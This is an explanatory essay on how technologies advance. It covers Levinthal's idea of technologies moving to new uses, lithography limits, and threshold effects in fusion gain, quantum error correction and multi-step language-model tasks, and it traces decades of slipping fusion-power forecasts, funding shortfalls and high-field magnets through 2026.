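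All of this evidence comes from established industries that make a standard product in bulk. In these industries, small savings are easy to find and count, and the next large change may be decades away, so the same shares may not hold for a young technology.

### Moving a technology to a new use

In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Levinthal (1998) tried to reconcile the two sides with an analogy from biology. A new species can form when part of a population moves into a new habitat. The animals that move are at first almost identical to those that stay behind, but the new habitat favours different traits and the two groups gradually diverge. Levinthal argues that, similarly, the critical event in technology is when people apply an existing technology to a new use with little change to it. The technology then develops in a new direction because the new users want different things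 from it. If they also have more money to spend, it develops much faster.

Levinthal's main example is wireless communication. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz built laboratory equipment to produce and detect electromagnetic waves. Guglielmo Marconi adapted the same principle to send telegraph messages, and had a commercial business by 1897. Hertz had only needed to detect waves inside a laboratory, but Marconi's customers wanted messages to travel as far as possible, so engineers started working on range. Others adapted wireless to carry speech, and broadcasting to the public began around 1920. The technology was over thirty years old by then, though a family buying its first radio might have thought it had appeared suddenly.

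The locomotive also fits this pattern. It hauled coal slowly at a few mines for years before anyone built a railway between cities for it, and speed mattered more for carrying passengers than for carrying coal. Nuclear weapons don't fit, because the atomic bomb wasn't an existing explosive moved to a new market. Levinthal's mechanism explains how something can look like a breakthrough without being one, but it doesn't show that all breakthroughs are of this kind.

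*Technology Evolution (2012)* also focuses on customers to explain why industries often begin by improving what a product can do and later concentrate on making it more cheaply. Anderson and Tushman's cycle attributes this shift to the arrival of a dominant design, after which firms have less reason to experiment with the product. *Technology Evolution* offers a simpler explanation, that firms are responding to buyers with different requirements. Firms have to improve a technology's performance first if it works too poorly for anyone to buy, and lower its price if it works but costs too much.

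### Progress before the first sale

A technology can also improve a great deal before it has any customers. Enos collected dates for 35 inventions in various industries and measured the time from first conception to first commercial use. The average was 13.6 years, but the median was only eight, because a few very slow cases pull the average up, including the fluorescent lamp (79 years) and the mechanical cotton picker (53 years). These figures are rough, because he chose inventions whose dates were easy to find and the date of a first conception is always somewhat arbitrary.

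Wright's law cannot be applied to the years before commercial production, since there is no output to measure. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015), Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee examined 13 technologies, including transistors made from organic materials, whose cost or performance improved substantially without commercial production. They traced the gains to research and development that created new materials, changed the processes for making devices, and made the devices' features smaller.

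In organic transistors, for example, a common measure of progress is how easily electric charge moves through the material. Researchers can improve this without a factory or a customer, either by designing a new molecule or by finding a better way to lay down an existing one so that its crystals have fewer defects.

Funk and Magee selected technologies that had improved quickly, so we can't tell from their sample how many others stalled in the laboratory. But the sample is enough to show that a technology can improve rapidly without being in production. People who judge a technology by what is on sale will miss this progress and may be surprised by how good the first product is.

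### The limits of optical lithography

Mokyr's argument depends on small improvements eventually running out. That is sometimes true, but experts can be badly wrong about when it will happen. A good example is optical lithography, the method by which chipmakers print circuits. They shine light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called a resist. The smallest feature they can print is roughly

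smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The number k depends on the resist, the mask and how well the manufacturer controls the process.

Around 1980 many engineers expected the method to fail at features of about one micrometre, or 1,000 nanometres, and companies spent heavily on X-rays and electron beams as replacements. The expectation was reasonable given the equipment they had. With light of 436 nanometres, an aperture of 0.28 and k at 0.8, the formula gives a limit of about 1,250 nanometres. But all three numbers could change. With light of 193 nanometres, an aperture of 1.35 and k at 0.28, the limit is 40 nanometres, and chipmakers were printing features about that size by 2010.

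Rebecca Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995) covers the earlier years of optical lithography, which by then had already outlasted several predictions of its end. She found that the supposed natural limit rested on assumptions about the rest of the system. Lens makers produced better lenses than experts had thought possible, resists improved, and chipmakers learned to work with much less room for error. The physics in the formula was right, but forecasters had mistakenly treated the current values of k and the aperture as physical constants.

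Henderson's history casts doubt on using an S-curve to decide that a technology is finished. It also suggests a reason to doubt some claims that only a radical replacement will do, since the people developing the replacement may be comparing its future with the older technology's present.

### Parts, products and whole economies

The two camps disagree partly because they look at different things. Suppose a machine has 50 parts that each cost the same. Every year, engineers radically redesign two of them, immediately halving the cost of those two, and they redesign each part only once. Those two parts make up 4% of the machine's original cost, so its total cost falls by 2% of the original figure each year. After 25 years the machine costs half as much as it did. A historian of any single part could accurately describe one revolution and decades of stagnation, even though the cost of the whole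 machine fell by the same amount every year.

Replacing mercury lamps with lasers was an abrupt change in one component of lithography, but chip features shrank more steadily because other engineers were improving lenses and resists at the same time. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, recommend viewing innovation as a series of changes in a complete system, which includes the production facilities and the market as well as the hardware.

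In *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, Field (1994) makes the same point about whole economies. Technological change contributes a fairly stable amount to overall growth, but this average hides industries where little changes for decades, or even centuries, before a breakthrough arrives with little warning. Economists using national statistics therefore tend to see gradual progress where historians of a single industry tend to see upheaval.

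Nuclear weapons, however, were a jump whether the unit is the bomb, the explosive inside it or the explosive power a single aircraft could carry, so the choice of unit does not always decide the answer. Another question is whether small improvements would continue without big inventions. Enos cannot answer it for refineries, because he ends each old process's improvement phase when a new process replaces it. Nobody knows how much more engineers could have improved the Burton process had they kept working on it. Chemical explosives are a better test. A thousand years of work added little to their power, so Mokyr was right, at least on that measure, that small improvements eventually run out.

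## How can steady improvement give a sudden result?

Small improvements can produce a sudden result when they take a system past a threshold, a level beyond which its behaviour or usefulness changes sharply. The first non-stop Atlantic flight came when the slowly growing range of aircraft became long enough to cross the ocean. Fusion plasmas, quantum computers and language models also have thresholds, and in each case a short formula shows how steady progress in one quantity can cause an abrupt change in another.

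### A plasma that heats itself

When deuterium and tritium fuse, they produce a neutron and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. The neutron carries about four-fifths of the energy and flies straight out of the plasma. The alpha particle is electrically charged, so a magnetic field can hold it in, and its fifth of the energy heats the fuel. A plasma at a steady temperature gains heat as fast as it loses it:

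external heating + (fusion power ÷ 5) = heat losses

At ignition, alpha particles cover the losses on their own. Let x be the triple product as a share of its value at ignition, and suppose that the temperature stays fixed and radiation is negligible. Doubling the confinement time halves the losses. Doubling the density doubles the losses but quadruples the fusion power, because there are twice as many nuclei and each meets twice as many others. Either change doubles x, and either doubles the share of the losses that alpha particles cover. That share is therefore x itself. Fusion power is 5x times the losses, external heating is 1 − x times the losses, and the fusion gain is

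Q = 5x ÷ (1 − x)

As an illustration, suppose a research programme starts at 1% of the ignition value and keeps doubling its triple product.

| Share of ignition value (x) | Fusion gain (Q) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 0.64 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | no limit |

With each of the first four doublings of the triple product, Q roughly doubles but stays below breakeven, which comes at x = 1/6. Q reaches 10 at x = 2/3. From x = 0.64, a 25% increase in the triple product raises Q to 20, and another 25% increase leads to ignition.

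The formula is simple but fairly accurate. Wurzel and Hsu's calculation, which includes radiation, also puts breakeven at about a sixth of the triple product for ignition. At x = 1/2, where alpha particles supply half the heating, the formula gives a Q of 5, which matches the figure in *Introduction to Stability and Turbulent Transport in Magnetic Confinement Fusion Plasmas* (2025).

Q has no upper limit because it is fusion power divided by external heating, and external heating can fall to zero. If losses stay constant, going from x = 0.8 to x = 0.99 raises Q from 20 to 495 but raises fusion power by only 24%. Most of that increase in Q is worth little to a power plant. The magnetic plant in the first section's example would feed back 24% of its output at Q = 20 and 1% at Q = 495.

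Laser fusion has a sharper threshold. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that in the type of experiment done at the National Ignition Facility, only about 0.6% of the laser's energy heats the hot spot at the centre of the fuel. Multiplying the formula by 0.006 gives a Q of 0.03 at x = 0.5, and breakeven only at x = 0.97. A laser experiment therefore more or less has to ignite to break even. After ignition, the reactions spread into the colder fuel around the hot spot, and Wurzel and Hsu note that the triple product is then no longer a useful guide to the gain.

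The formula also assumes that a plasma loses heat in the same way whether it heats itself or is heated by outside power. *How Fusion-Born Alpha Particles Suppress Microturbulence in Burning Plasmas* (2026) reports simulations in which alpha particles substantially improve confinement. If that is right, the last stretch before ignition would be even steeper than in the table. But no magnetic machine has yet produced a plasma heated mainly by alpha particles, so they might instead make confinement worse.

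### Qubits that correct each other

A surface code of distance d arranges its data qubits in a grid with d on each side. With the extra qubits that detect errors, it needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits for one logical qubit. Let p be the chance that a physical operation fails, and p_th the threshold. For odd d, the logical error rate is roughly

A × (p ÷ p_th)^((d + 1) ÷ 2)

where A is a constant that researchers fit to experiments or simulations.

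*Surface codes* (2012) explains the exponent with a row of five data qubits. Errors on two of them can produce the same measurements as errors on the other three. The correction software acts as if two errors occurred, since that is likelier, so it takes at least three errors to cause a wrong correction. In general, (d + 1) ÷ 2 errors have to coincide, which is less likely in a larger code, but a larger code also has more places where they can coincide. The first effect is stronger below the threshold, and the second is stronger above it.

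Suppose a calculation needs a logical error rate of 10^−12, and A is 0.1. These illustrative figures give:

| Physical error rate | Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical qubits from a million physical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold | none works | – | 0 |
| 0.9 × threshold | 481 | about 463,000 | 2 |
| 1/2 of threshold | 73 | about 10,700 | 93 |
| 1/10 of threshold | 21 | about 880 | 1,135 |
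| 1/50 of threshold | 13 | about 340 | 2,967 |

Just below the threshold, cutting physical errors by less than half reduces the number of qubits needed more than fortyfold. Far below it, cutting errors fivefold reduces the number only 2.6-fold. *A Fault-Tolerant Honeycomb Memory* (2021) also concludes that reducing errors from half the threshold to a tenth of it is extremely valuable, and that going from a tenth to a fiftieth matters far less. According to *Reducing quantum error correction overhead using soft information* (2025), experiments with superconducting qubits had reached error rates of about half the threshold, while resource estimates for large machines often assumed rates below a tenth of it.

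The choice of A makes little difference to the count. If A is 0.03, the value that *Surface codes* fitted to its simulations, the count at half the threshold falls from 10,700 to about 9,500, and the count at a tenth of the threshold does not change.

A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes errors occur independently. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports a test of this by Google's researchers, who used a simpler code that corrects only one type of error at a time. About once an hour, a burst of errors affected roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once. However large the code, these bursts stopped the logical error rate from falling below about 10^−10, a hundred times the target in the table.

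The qubit counts also apply only to the surface code, and other codes may need far fewer. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) covers the best-known quantum method for factoring large numbers. Its qubit count for an entire computer is lower than the surface code's count for one logical qubit when the error rate is half the threshold.

### Tasks with many steps

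Suppose a language model has to complete 100 steps in a row and any mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability r^100. That is 0.003% when r is 90%, 37% when r is 99%, and 90% when r is 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same assumptions to work out how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success, s:

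number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(r)

A system that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% reliability, that rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, which could easily look like stagnation, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times longer.

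Sinha and colleagues then tested real models. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. Every turn, they named a word and asked the model to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Models became less reliable as the task went on, partly because they made more mistakes when the record contained earlier ones. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record, later accuracy dropped further.

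Models trained to reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. A new method caused that jump, so not every sudden gain on long tasks comes from a slightly better r.

Reliability on single steps can also be a poor guide to success on long tasks. *h1* (2025) chained school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next. A model that solved more than 80% of single problems solved only 6.7% of chains of four, although the formula would predict about half. Training on chains of up to three raised its success rate on chains of four to 15.6%. The formula can also underestimate success, since a model that fixes its mistakes does not need to get every step right the first time.

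### Falling costs and rival prices

The price of the existing product is another threshold. Suppose a new type of generator makes electricity for 40 cents a kilowatt-hour and its cost falls by 10% a year. A few remote islands pay more than 40 cents for diesel power, so the generator is useful to them at once. Everyone else pays between 9 and 11 cents. The generator's cost takes about 12 years to reach 11 cents but only about two more to reach 9, so after years of being useful only to islands, it quickly becomes the cheapest choice for everyone.

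The speed of this change depends on how similar the rival prices are. If customers were spread evenly across prices from 8 to 30 cents, the same fall in cost would undercut those prices gradually, between about year 3 and year 15. Adoption would lag behind in both cases, as it did with the strawberry-picking machine.

A small gain in reliability can also take a model past a price threshold. Suppose each attempt at the 100-step task costs $1, failures are easy to spot, and a person would charge $20 for the same work. The average cost of a success is $1 ÷ r^100, where r is the reliability per step. That is about $59 at 96% reliability, $21 at 97% and $7.50 at 98%. A gain of two percentage points therefore cuts the cost from about three times the person's price to less than half of it.

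### Are the jumps in the models or in the scoring?

Researchers have had a well-known dispute over a similar question about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On some tests, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

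*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2023 reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a steady rise in the probability of getting each part right can look like a jump. When they plotted smoother measures, such as the loss, most of the jumps disappeared, though they accepted that some genuine jumps might exist.

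The argument uses the same arithmetic as the 100-step task. If a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right 50% of the time, the whole answer is right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. However, someone who needs the whole number gets nothing from nine correct digits. In such cases the jump in the score misrepresents how the model's capability grew, but it does show when the model became useful.

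Later experiments found jumps that better scoring does not remove. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of different random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models did well, others did badly, and few fell in between. The share that did well grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump at a size that depended partly on luck.

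Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had caused the split by replacing it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer. The two groups remained. They found a similar split when they partly reset a language model with half a billion weights and retrained it 80 times on text that included multiple-choice questions. Much of the jump in that experiment came from learning to answer in the required format, a modest ability.

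Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside language models by studying copies saved at different points in training, with ten training runs for each of five model sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed near zero for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, several attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier word counts, changed from spreading their weight evenly to concentrating it on the relevant words. Copying the new attention patterns into the earlier version of the model recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that the patterns caused it.

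The jump came at different times in different runs, and in some small models it never came. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten models jumped. This connects jumps during training with jumps across model sizes, because if training stops at a fixed point, a larger model is more likely to have jumped by then.

A model can go through many such jumps while its overall loss falls smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found them by separating the loss on individual examples, since averaging over all the examples hides the jumps.

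The sceptics were therefore right about some reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reaches the same conclusion and describes the question of which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model as unsettled. The clearest evidence for real jumps comes from small models, because training a very large one dozens of times would cost too much. Nobody yet knows how many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed involved real jumps.

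### Why thresholds are hard to date

The formulas explain why a result can be sudden, but to predict when it will happen, a forecaster also needs to know where the threshold is, how far the technology is from it and how fast it is approaching. A quantity at 1% of its threshold will reach it in about 18 years if it grows by 30% a year, 25 years at 20%, and 48 years at 10%. In fusion, the curve of Q against x would be the same in all three cases, but Q would take a different number of years to follow it.

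Thresholds can also move. The first quantum error-correcting codes required physical error rates below about 0.01%, according to Quanta Magazine. In 2006 two researchers showed that an optimised surface code could tolerate about 1%, a hundredfold increase that required no improvement in the qubits. Price thresholds often become harder to meet, because the existing product gets cheaper too. If the generator's rivals cut their prices by 5% a year, it would take 24 years rather than 12 to undercut the price its first customers pay, which starts at 11 cents.

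Predicting when an emergent ability will appear is even harder, because researchers often do not know the relevant threshold until a model has crossed it. One approach is to relate abilities to a model's loss instead of its size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once the loss falls below a tipping point, even when they are scored on a continuous scale. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the probability that a training run acquires an ability and how well the successful runs perform. This requires many runs at each size, which is affordable for small models but not for the largest ones.

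## Why has fusion power so long been decades away?

The thresholds for fusion are well understood, but since the 1950s physicists have misjudged when the first power plant would be built. In 1951 the American government began funding Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton physicist who planned three machines of increasing size. According to IFP, Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have a prototype power reactor running within a decade. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that scientists would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades.

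The next generation was a little more cautious. Temming, in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, recalls a forecast by the physicist David Rose from February 1968. Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, or between about 1993 and 2003.

By the 1970s physicists were joking that a reactor was "always just 20 years away". Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* traces the version in its title to a 1990 issue of *BusinessWeek*. The magazine quoted the physicist Robert Park, who added that the wait now seemed to be 60 years.

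### Forty-five publications

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always decades away. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. From each they took the predicted number of years until fusion, using the midpoint if the forecast was a range. They separated forecasts of a demonstration plant, the first to supply a grid, from forecasts of a commercial one, and fitted a curve to each group. The expected wait peaked at 53.0 years in 2001 for a commercial plant and at 29.2 years in 2006 for a demonstration plant, and fell after each peak.

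Takeda and colleagues conclude that fusion is getting closer and that progress is accelerating. Their own figures, which match their curve for demonstration plants, look less impressive when converted into dates:

| Year of forecast | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

The date when scientists expected fusion power slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by about ten in the second. It did not change in the third, from 2013 to 2023.

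The data are also thin. Only one of the forecasts for a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, so the early part of that curve is close to guesswork. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke itself. One entry, recorded as a forecast of 50 years, is a 2011 book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues argue that writers choose which version of the joke to repeat, so the number should reflect what those writers expect, but that seems a stretch. Straight-line fits show the wait shrinking by 2.5 years a decade for demonstration plants and 4.3 for commercial ones, but neither trend is statistically significant. Takeda also has a stake in the subject as a co-founder of the company Kyoto Fusioneering.

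Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, offers another rule, drawn from sixty years in the field: the promised wait for a reactor was always about as long as the research programmes had already been running. Counting from 1951, this gives a wait of 50 years in 2001, close to the peak wait for commercial plants in the review. But it gives 71 years in 2022, when the publications in the review expected between 8 and 28. Forecasters have become more optimistic since the 2000s, though not necessarily more accurate.

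### What the machines achieved

Plasmas improved enormously while the forecasts slipped. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) reports that tokamaks improved confinement several million-fold over about two decades. It also quotes a 2001 government report that fusion experiments in the early 1970s produced a tenth of a watt for a hundredth of a second. By 2001, the energy released was ten billion times greater.

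The trend then went flat. Wurzel and Hsu plot the record triple product and fusion gain against the date of each experiment. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton set the tokamak record for triple product in 1996 and still held it in 2025. In 1997, the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain reached a fusion gain, or Q, of about 0.67, the highest of any tokamak. JET later set records for the energy released in a single experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but at a Q of only 0.33 and 0.37. By then the aim was to hold a plasma for longer, not to raise the gain.

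The triple product can mislead because the value needed for breakeven depends on temperature. TFTR owed its record to nuclei at more than 460 million degrees, hotter than the best range for deuterium and tritium, which is partly why JET had a higher gain with a lower triple product. The fuel in MagLIF, an American experiment, was far too cool for breakeven at about 30 million degrees, even though its triple product appears to be at breakeven on the plot by date. Start-ups are further from breakeven than their publicity might suggest. The best published result from the British company Tokamak Energy is a triple product of 6.3 × 10^18, about 1.4% of the idealised value for breakeven.

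Supporters of fusion often point out that until the 1990s the triple product grew about as fast as the power of computer chips. IFP considers this misleading because chips already worked and fusion reactors did not, and a machine that barely works still barely works after it gets twice as good. Other technologies improved much faster when they were at that stage. Marconi extended the range of radio 370,000-fold in seven years, and the power of fission reactors rose 20-million-fold in twelve. Although the general point holds, the fission figure is a little unfair because physicists deliberately ran the first reactor at half a watt.

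### The ignition shots

In the shot that first passed breakeven, on 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility fired 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder turned the light into X-rays, which crushed a capsule of fuel the size of a peppercorn. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) reports that the shot released about 3.15 megajoules. How good that is depends on which input one counts:

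| Input | Energy | Output ÷ input |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching the capsule | about 0.25 MJ | about 13 |
| Laser light | 2.05 MJ | 1.5 |
| Electricity from the grid | about 300 MJ | about 0.01 |

The result followed 13 years of experiments, though it looked sudden. The facility had missed its original 2012 target for ignition, and in 2016 its funding agency doubted that it would ever succeed. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules. Follow-up shots went badly, and the researchers worked out that defects in the capsules were letting shell material mix into the fuel. The successful shot used a shell about 10% thicker and about 8% more laser energy. These small changes more than doubled the output, which is typical of a system near a steep threshold.

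The record gain of 4.13 dates from 7 April 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that 2.08 megajoules of laser light released 8.6 megajoules in that shot. The same design had earlier given 5 megajoules, and the laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. The record still stood in March 2026 (Evangelista, 2026). The laboratory has lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it repairs worn optics. It plans to raise the maximum to 2.6 megajoules, which it says could allow yields above 30 megajoules.

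Even 30 megajoules is only a tenth of the electricity that the laser drew in 2022. The record shot released 2.4 kilowatt-hours of heat, so one such shot a day would average 100 watts. With a laser this inefficient, a plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would need a Q of about 365 just to run the laser. The facility uses 1980s technology, and newer lasers waste far less energy. Its main purpose is to help maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (Thomas, 2022) reports that Livermore's director, Kim Budil, was cautious when announcing the 2022 result. She estimated that a power plant would take "a few decades" of well-funded research, rather than the five or six that she said people used to predict.

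### Harder physics than expected

Spitzer based his timetable on a theory that treated the particles in a plasma as independent. His first machine reached about half the expected temperature, and the plasma escaped far faster than the theory predicted. In 1957 British physicists announced that they had achieved fusion in a machine called ZETA. They withdrew the claim a few months later, because they had misjudged the temperature because of a few stray fast particles. People had wrongly expected fusion to come quickly, since the first fission reactor started running only four years after the discovery of fission.

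The tokamak ended more than a decade of disappointment. In 1968 Soviet physicists announced that their tokamaks had heated plasma to 10 million degrees, with confinement times of up to 0.02 seconds. Princeton's best machine had reached 1 million degrees and 0.001 seconds. Most Western physicists suspected another measurement error until a British team took a new laser thermometer to the Soviet Union and confirmed the result in 1969.

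Nobody really knew why tokamaks worked so well. Engineers built bigger ones and fitted rules to the results. One such rule was that doubling a tokamak's radius might quadruple its confinement time. In 1982 German researchers accidentally discovered a state, now called H-mode, in which the plasma suddenly holds its heat much better. For decades physicists could produce this state but struggled to predict how much heating it would take. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) describes a model from the Swiss institute EPFL that can now calculate the heating needed.

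Difficult physics explains the failures of the 1950s and 1960s well, but it explains the plateau after 1997 less well. By then a tokamak had come within a factor of two of breakeven, and the obvious next step was to build a larger one.

### The 1976 plan

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of money. After the oil crisis of 1973, American spending on fusion rose quickly and reached $316 million in 1977. The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five levels of effort, each with a date for a demonstration reactor.

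| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Basic research | perhaps never | not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slower programmes were not much cheaper, and level II cost more than level IV, because a slow programme has to pay its staff for longer. $15 billion in 1978 dollars is roughly $75 billion today.

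Congress endorsed the goal in 1980 with a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion programme, but it never provided the money. Level III required about $650 million in 1984, in 1978 dollars. Actual spending peaked that year at $468.5 million, or about $300 million in 1978 dollars. Oil had become cheaper, and the Reagan administration thought private companies should develop reactors. Livermore finished a large machine of another type, mothballed it the next day, and cancelled it in 1986 without running an experiment. Congress cut the budget from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997 and ordered the closure of TFTR. According to IFP, funding since the 1980s has stayed below even level I, which might never lead to a reactor.

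Supporters of fusion widely share a chart comparing these funding levels with the actual budgets. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Carlos Paz-Soldan likewise argues that fusion stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough to solve its problems, not because the physics was impossible. He runs a fusion research centre at Columbia University, so he would benefit from larger budgets, but he is right that funding fell far short of what the plan required.

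The chart doesn't show that the plan would have worked if Congress had paid for it. Its dates depended on good results at every stage, and according to the plan, optimism or pessimism about those results substantially changes the dates. Under level III, work on a reactor to test ignition would have begun in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to start. TFTR is a fair test of the plan because the government did pay for it. It produced its first plasma in 1982 instead of mid-1981, and in 1994 it reached a Q of about 0.3, short of the breakeven its designers had aimed for.

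American budgets also can't explain the whole delay, because the plan put the United States at only a third of the world's fusion effort. Europe and Japan built tokamaks as large as TFTR, but they didn't build a power plant either. Funding also hasn't always kept projects on time. The National Ignition Facility got its funding, but it cost about $3.5 billion against an early estimate of $1 billion and achieved ignition ten years late.

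Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, makes a narrower and more believable claim. He wrote in 2004 that magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition by then if the United States had built the Compact Ignition Tokamak, as an official panel in 1990 had assumed it would. The cuts are a good explanation of why no tokamak has yet tested a plasma that mostly heats itself. Nobody knows what such a test would have found, or how long a working power plant would have taken after it.

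### Large, slow machines

Turchi compares fusion with electric rocket engines, which people also used to call 30 years away. Hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Engineers could quickly build, test and improve these engines, but useful fusion experiments may be too expensive and slow to improve fusion in the same way.

ITER, an international tokamak in the south of France, is the extreme case. It grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1985. The 1997 design would have produced 1,500 megawatts of fusion power, cost $10 billion and been ready in 2008. The partners objected to the price, and the United States left in 1998. A smaller design was meant to produce 500 megawatts with a Q of 10, cost $5 billion and start in 2016. The official cost has since passed $20 billion. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034 and the first experiments with deuterium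 and tritium at full power to 2039.

Level III of the 1976 plan scheduled the machine after TFTR for 1985. ITER is meant to do roughly the same job, but not until 2039. The delay is partly political, since dozens of countries share the work and the decisions. But ITER's size follows from rules that engineers learned in the 1970s. With the magnets they had, the surest way to hold a plasma's heat for longer was to make the tokamak bigger.

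### Did researchers promise too much?

Scientists who need money for a reactor have a reason to say it is close. Spitzer's timetable helped to win a government programme, and the 1976 plan in effect showed Congress what different timetables would cost. Start-ups now make similar promises to investors.

It is hard to show that this pressure distorted the forecasts, though. If it were the main reason for short forecasts, scientists would have kept making them when budgets were tight. Instead, they predicted the longest waits around 2000, just after the worst cuts. Budil also had every reason to promote laser fusion power in December 2022, but said it was decades away.

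Many of the old forecasts were conditional, but people tended to forget the conditions. In 1995 a review panel thought a demonstration reactor by about 2025 was reasonable if it was funded. AIP reported at the time that the panel also warned of a "strong probability" that the funding would not come. The panel was right about the budget, though someone who remembers only the date will count this as another failed prediction.

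### Stronger magnets

A tokamak can be small if its magnets are strong enough. The pressure that a magnetic field can hold grows with the square of its strength, and at a given temperature the fusion power in each cubic metre grows with the square of the pressure. If the plasma uses the same share of the available pressure, then:

fusion power per cubic metre ∝ (field strength)^4

Doubling the field therefore gives 16 times as much power from the same volume. ITER's field is 5.3 tesla at the centre of the plasma. SPARC, the tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, should reach 12.2 tesla, which by this formula allows about 28 times as much power per cubic metre as ITER.

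ITER's magnets use alloys and compounds of niobium, which stop superconducting if the magnetic field gets too strong. The alternative grew out of work by two IBM physicists in Zurich, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who in 1986 discovered a ceramic that superconducts at an unusually high temperature. The next year other researchers found the material behind the 140-year jump in AI Impacts' list. Its high working temperature made headlines, but fusion engineers care more that it can carry large currents in fields too strong for niobium when cooled to about 20 degrees above absolute zero.

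It took more than three decades to turn the ceramic into a large fusion magnet. The material is brittle, and current does not pass easily from one crystal to the next unless the crystals line up. Manufacturers had to learn to grow a very thin, well-aligned layer on flexible metal tape, and then to make kilometres of the tape at an affordable price. In 2015 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a compact tokamak designed around this tape. In September 2021 MIT and Commonwealth tested a large magnet that reached 20 tesla. Commonwealth raised $1.8 billion soon afterwards, and IFP describes a bandwagon effect as other investors looked for fusion companies to back.

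### Fusion in late 2026

Private companies now set much of the pace in fusion, and more than 50 of them have raised a total of $14.2 billion since 2021. Commonwealth is the best funded. Its SPARC machine is designed to exceed a Q of 2, and the company's simulations predict about 11. In 2021 Commonwealth expected to demonstrate net fusion energy in 2025. In January 2026 it said that it had installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets and would switch the machine on in 2027. SPARC will not generate electricity, but a later plant in Virginia is supposed to do so in the early 2030s, and the Italian energy company Eni has agreed to buy more than $1 billion of that plant's power.

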